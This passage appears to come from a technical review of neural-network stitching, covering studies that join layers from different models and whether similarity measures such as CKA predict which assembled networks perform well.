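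Sanyal and colleagues also joined the early layers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to the late layers of a 3-billion-parameter one. They fine-tuned their networks for ten epochs on part of a question set. On the remaining questions, these networks scored slightly higher than slightly larger ones joined by a fixed rule. In the smaller pair of networks, the ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap, was 0.593 for theirs and 0.576 for the one joined by a fixed rule.

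### Assembly without task training

Two other systems keep the original layers fixed and fit the connections by direct matching, so the parts cannot adapt to the task. *StitchNet* (Teerapittayanon, Comiter and colleagues, 2023) cuts five ImageNet networks into 48 fragments. It starts with the first fragment of one network and adds others in turn. For each candidate, it computes the CKA between the output of the network so far and the input the fragment received in its original network. It multiplies these scores along the chain and drops any chain whose product falls to 0.5 or below. A least-squares map, fitted on 32 images, connects each new fragment.

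This produced 89 networks for telling cats from dogs. The best was 95% accurate, compared with 85% for the best original. But the originals had to choose among 1,000 classes, and fitting the maps only on cats and dogs may have pushed the assembled networks towards those answers without giving them better features. The researchers also report improvements over the originals on bean diseases and food photographs, but the test sets had only 128 and about 30 images. Picking the best of many networks on so few images can easily produce an improvement by chance.

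*Stitching for Neuroevolution* froze two parent networks and trained all the stitching layers between them once, on 16,384 images. For ResNet-152 and EfficientNet-B4, this took about 17 minutes and created 309 switches, nearly all of which select either a parent's own activations or stitched ones. An evolutionary algorithm then searched for switch settings that gave high accuracy with little computation, without further training.

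Some of the resulting networks beat one parent and even the average of both parents' predictions on the images used for the search. On new images, the improvements seemed to disappear among the networks that needed less computation. Using many stitches tended to lower accuracy, so the search started from networks with only about six. Many of the networks it found were ensembles, in which the two parents share some layers and then combine their predictions. Combining predictions can raise accuracy even if the stitches are imperfect. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) builds stitched ensembles deliberately, and notes that splicing networks together doesn't necessarily improve performance.

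### What each system froze and trained

| System | Frozen | Trained | Random or mismatched parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, frozen version | All blocks | Stitching layers and classifier, 20 or 100 epochs | Blocks from other stages; random cuts |
| Yang and colleagues, full version | Nothing | Everything, 100 or 300 epochs | Same architectures trained from scratch did worse |
| Pan and colleagues | Nothing | Everything, 50 epochs | Untrained models failed to train |
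| Sanyal and colleagues | Nothing | Everything, 50 epochs | Other ways of choosing joins |
| Teerapittayanon and colleagues | All fragments | Nothing; least squares on 32 images | None; the search drops low-scoring fragments |
| *Stitching for Neuroevolution* | Both parents | Stitching layers, once, by direct matching | None |

The systems in which every part was trained have the best accuracy but provide the least evidence of compatibility, because retraining the later layers can make up for random early ones, as Bansal and colleagues had already found. The systems with frozen blocks provide more evidence, but none of these comparisons joins a frozen, untrained block to trained ones. Without that control, it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy comes from features the blocks share and how much from the stitching layers, the classifier or the last block.

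### Do similarity scores predict which assemblies work?

Balogh and Jelasity warn that assemblies like these may work for reasons other than similarity between the parts' representations. They found that task-trained stitching layers often succeed by producing out-of-distribution activations. The warning applies even more strongly when all the weights are trained, because the receiver can then learn to use such activations. Traft also joined very low layers to very high ones with frozen weights, so an assembly can work without matched layers. The warning applies less to the two systems that used direct matching, because Balogh and Jelasity found that accurate stitches made this way produced normal-looking activations.

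There is some evidence that similarity scores predict which assembled networks work, and a defender could argue that they would not if similarity were irrelevant. Teerapittayanon and colleagues found that networks with CKA scores above 0.9 were accurate, although some accurate networks had low scores. When Yang and colleagues took replacement blocks from a single network, their similarity measure ranked the blocks correctly. Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026), in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, trained a network to predict measures such as CKA from two models' weights alone. Its predictions identified useful stitching points in new models, although it had not been trained on stitching results.

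The strongest figures come from Sanyal and colleagues. Across stitches between Swin models, their score had a correlation of 0.84 with the loss of accuracy relative to the receiver. For CKA, the correlation was only 0.28. It rose to 0.51 when they computed CKA within each class and averaged the results, and their own score's correlation fell to 0.19 when they trained the probes on shuffled labels. (They cite Balogh and Jelasity as favouring task loss matching, which is the reverse of that paper's conclusion.)

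These results support a narrower claim than the defender needs. The successful score compares class predictions, and two models can make the same predictions while relying on different features. For example, a network that recognises cats by their ears and one that recognises them by their tails would get a good score.

Depth could also explain part of the correlation. A stitch at an early cut uses most of the larger model, so it should lose little accuracy. Probes on early blocks make vague predictions in both models, which could make the divergence low there whether or not the features match. Shuffling the labels would also remove this effect, because the probes would then be vague at every depth. Picking the joins with the lowest divergence overall did worse than Pan and colleagues' fixed rules, so Sanyal and colleagues compare only joins that use similar amounts of compute. A correlation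 among such joins would be better evidence.

Depth may likewise contribute to Lin and colleagues' result, since their predictor has access to the number of layers before each cut. Yang and colleagues' experiment with random cuts is a more direct check, because it removed the similarity grouping and kept the blocks frozen. Grouping by similarity added 1.5 points in that experiment, and 1.3 points when the researchers chose among 25 candidates by training them all.
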